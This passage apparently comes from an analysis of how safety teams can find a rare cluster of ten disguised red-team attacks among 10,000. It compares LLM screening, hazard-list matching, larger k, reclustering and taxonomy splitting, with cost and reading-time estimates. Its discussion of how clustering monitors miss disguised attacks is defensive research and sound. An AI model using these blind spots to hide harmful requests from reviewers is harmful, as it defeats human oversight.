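Asking a yes-or-no screening question about all 10,000 attacks would cost about $3 at the 2024 prices that Tamkin and colleagues used for Clio. Suppose the team asks whether each attack targets a family, and the model keeps 1,000 attacks, including nine of the ten letters. With 100 clusters, the average cluster now has ten attacks, so the letters could make up most of one. TnT-LLM would need only five batches, with about two letters in each. Screening is cheap and produces few false leads, but it works only if the team guesses the right subject, since a question about elections would have removed all ten letters.

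Scoring every text for concern avoids the guess, and it works well on ordinary traffic. If the ten letters were among 10,000 user conversations, and 1% of the others scored 4 or 5, the team could read all 110 high-scoring conversations in less than two hours. But high scores are normal among red-team attacks. If half the attacks score 4 or 5, the team has to read 5,000 texts to find the ten letters, which takes two weeks.

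For attacks, a more useful question is whether any entry on the hazard list specifically describes the request. Suppose a model correctly answers "no" for all ten letters and wrongly answers "no" for 5% of the other attacks. The team would then spend eight and a half hours reading 510 attacks, with 50 false leads for every letter. The model calls would cost less than $5.

The team needs to find only one letter, because it can then search for similar attacks. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) tested this idea on rare meanings of words. A search that started from an example needed far fewer samples to reach the rare meanings than standard methods of choosing which texts to label. The benefit was larger for "goal" than for "manual". Reading the 50 attacks closest to the first letter would take less than an hour, though it could miss letters in other disguises.

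If the model had an independent 50% chance of flagging each of the ten letters, it would flag at least one 99.9% of the time. But its mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A model that accepts "fraud" as a specific description of one letter will probably accept it for the others.

A model could instead write a new label whenever the existing ones don't fit. In *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of online advice, six models did this for one post at a time and produced 930 labels, which Claude Sonnet 4 merged into 70 categories. With about 13 labels per category, a label for the letters could easily be lost. A person could read all 930 labels before the merge in about 80 minutes, at five seconds each. The prompt would also need to change, because the models were told to write labels that were not specific to one post, so they could write "fraud" instead of "letters from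 a dead mother".

### More clusters

Raising k from 100 to 1,000 reduces the average cluster to ten attacks, so the letters could have a cluster to themselves. At Clio's 2024 prices, naming the clusters would cost about $19 instead of $3, and reading the names would take 83 minutes instead of eight. Many of the names would be nearly identical, because a common attack with 2,000 examples would be split across around 200 clusters.

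*Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) supports using more clusters. In its example, k-means fails to separate groups of unequal size when k equals the true number of groups, but a larger k gives purer clusters, which a later step merges. The paper mentions a suggestion to use one cluster for every four data points, which here would mean 2,500 clusters and three and a half hours of reading names. Reading all 10,000 summaries at ten seconds each would take 28 hours, so with enough clusters, reading the names instead saves little time.

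Evidence from labelled text suggests that separating out a group of ten is difficult but not hopeless. In *Towards Real-world Scenario*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024) made the categories in CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, unequal in size. At the most extreme setting, the smallest category was a tenth the size of the largest, which works out at about a dozen texts in a collection of several thousand. Their method's accuracy fell from 95.6% with equal categories to 82.4% at this setting, and it was 71% for the smallest 30% of categories.

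Those results come from an easier task than clustering the letters, because the method had labelled examples from three-quarters of the categories and only the remaining quarter were new. The method also encourages clusters of similar size without requiring them. When the researchers let the expected sizes follow the model's predictions, accuracy on the smallest categories fell to 31%. A preference for equal sizes therefore seems to protect small groups when k is close to the real number of categories, although it hides them when k is too low.

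Removing repetition within each cluster could have some of the same effect without adding clusters. Mukku and colleagues report that a model given raw groups of feedback can miss specific requests "buried in repetitive content", so their method first condenses each group into distinct statements. If the 90 familiar frauds came from a few templates, they might reduce to four statements and the letters to one. The letters would then be one in five statements instead of one in ten conversations, which still isn't enough to change the cluster's name. But if every cluster reduced to five statements, a person could read all 500 statements instead of the names in 83 minutes.

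### Reclustering the remainder

Reading GoalEx's remainder of 3,400 attacks would take 57 hours. The team could instead run GoalEx again on the remainder. If each run covered 66% of the attacks it received, three more runs would shrink the remainder to about 1,160, then 390, then 130. The last remainder would include all ten letters and take about two hours to read. If each answer cost as much as one of Clio's summaries, and each run checked every attack once against each of 30 candidates, the three extra runs would cost about $67 in total, compared with $135 for the first run.

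The letters would also be more likely to get their own description, since a prompt with 200 of the last 390 attacks would contain about five letters. These figures are optimistic because the attacks left after each run are the hardest to describe, so coverage would probably fall. A broad new description such as "mentions a family member" could also remove the letters from the remainder without revealing what they are.

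Reclustering the remainder with a much smaller minimum cluster size would be the obvious next step after a run like the one in *OmicsBench*, where 46% of the failed attempts belonged to no cluster. It is less useful with TnT-LLM, where the remainder is small enough to read, and it doesn't apply to Clio, which has no remainder.

### Splitting again within a category

Suppose TnT-LLM puts all ten letters in "Fraud and impersonation" along with 390 other attacks. Repeating the procedure within that category takes two batches, with about five letters in each. If the limit is 16 subcategories, they average 25 attacks each, so the ten letters could realistically get their own. Doing the same for all 25 categories gives 400 subcategory names, which take 33 minutes to read, and the models have to label the 10,000 attacks a second time. Repeating the procedure fails if the first level splits the letters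 across five categories, with two in each.

The rule for choosing which categories to split also matters. *TaxoAdapt* (2025), which arranges research papers, decides whether to expand a category by the number of papers in it. A rule like this would probably expand a category of 400 but might not expand one of 40 attacks, even if ten of them were letters. A person could read all 40 in 40 minutes if the category's name gave them some reason to open it.

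A model can match the 400 names against the hazard list so that the team reads the unmatched names first. *LOGOS* (2025) similarly compares clusters with a list of known failures. Eight clusters matched no entry, and two known failures had no cluster. Unmatched clusters are therefore worth reading, but even if every cluster matched an entry, the clustering could still have missed some hazards.

For these ten letters, the best plan is probably to ask whether the hazard list describes each attack and to split the broad categories. The question fails if the model accepts "fraud" as a description of all ten, but then the letters are likely to be together in a fraud category, where splitting works best. Together, the two remedies would take about nine hours of reading.

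### Which design choices matter

If an attack can belong to several categories, the team can also search for rare combinations. Suppose "tries to obtain money" fits 800 attacks and "mentions a death in the family" fits 40. The ten letters may be the only attacks that fit both. GoalEx's 30 candidates form 435 pairs, and a short program could use the answers GoalEx has already collected to list the pairs that share only a few attacks. The team could run the same search on TnT-LLM's lists of all applicable labels, but not if each attack is assigned to only one cluster.

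| Design choice | Makes the ten harder to find | Makes the ten easier to find |
|---|---|---|
| What the model summarises | The whole attack: ten disguises may lead to ten clusters | The attacker's aim: the ten may cluster together, if the model sees through the disguises |
| Number of categories | 25 or 100: a typical category is 10 to 40 times the size of the group | 1,000, or no fixed limit: the ten may get their own category, but there are many more names to read |
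| Membership | Single: each letter may appear only under "fraud" | Multiple: a rare combination of categories may isolate the ten |
| Remainder | None: the ten are always under some name, however poorly it fits | Allowed: the ten may be among 50 leftover attacks, which take under an hour to read, or among 3,400, which need another run |
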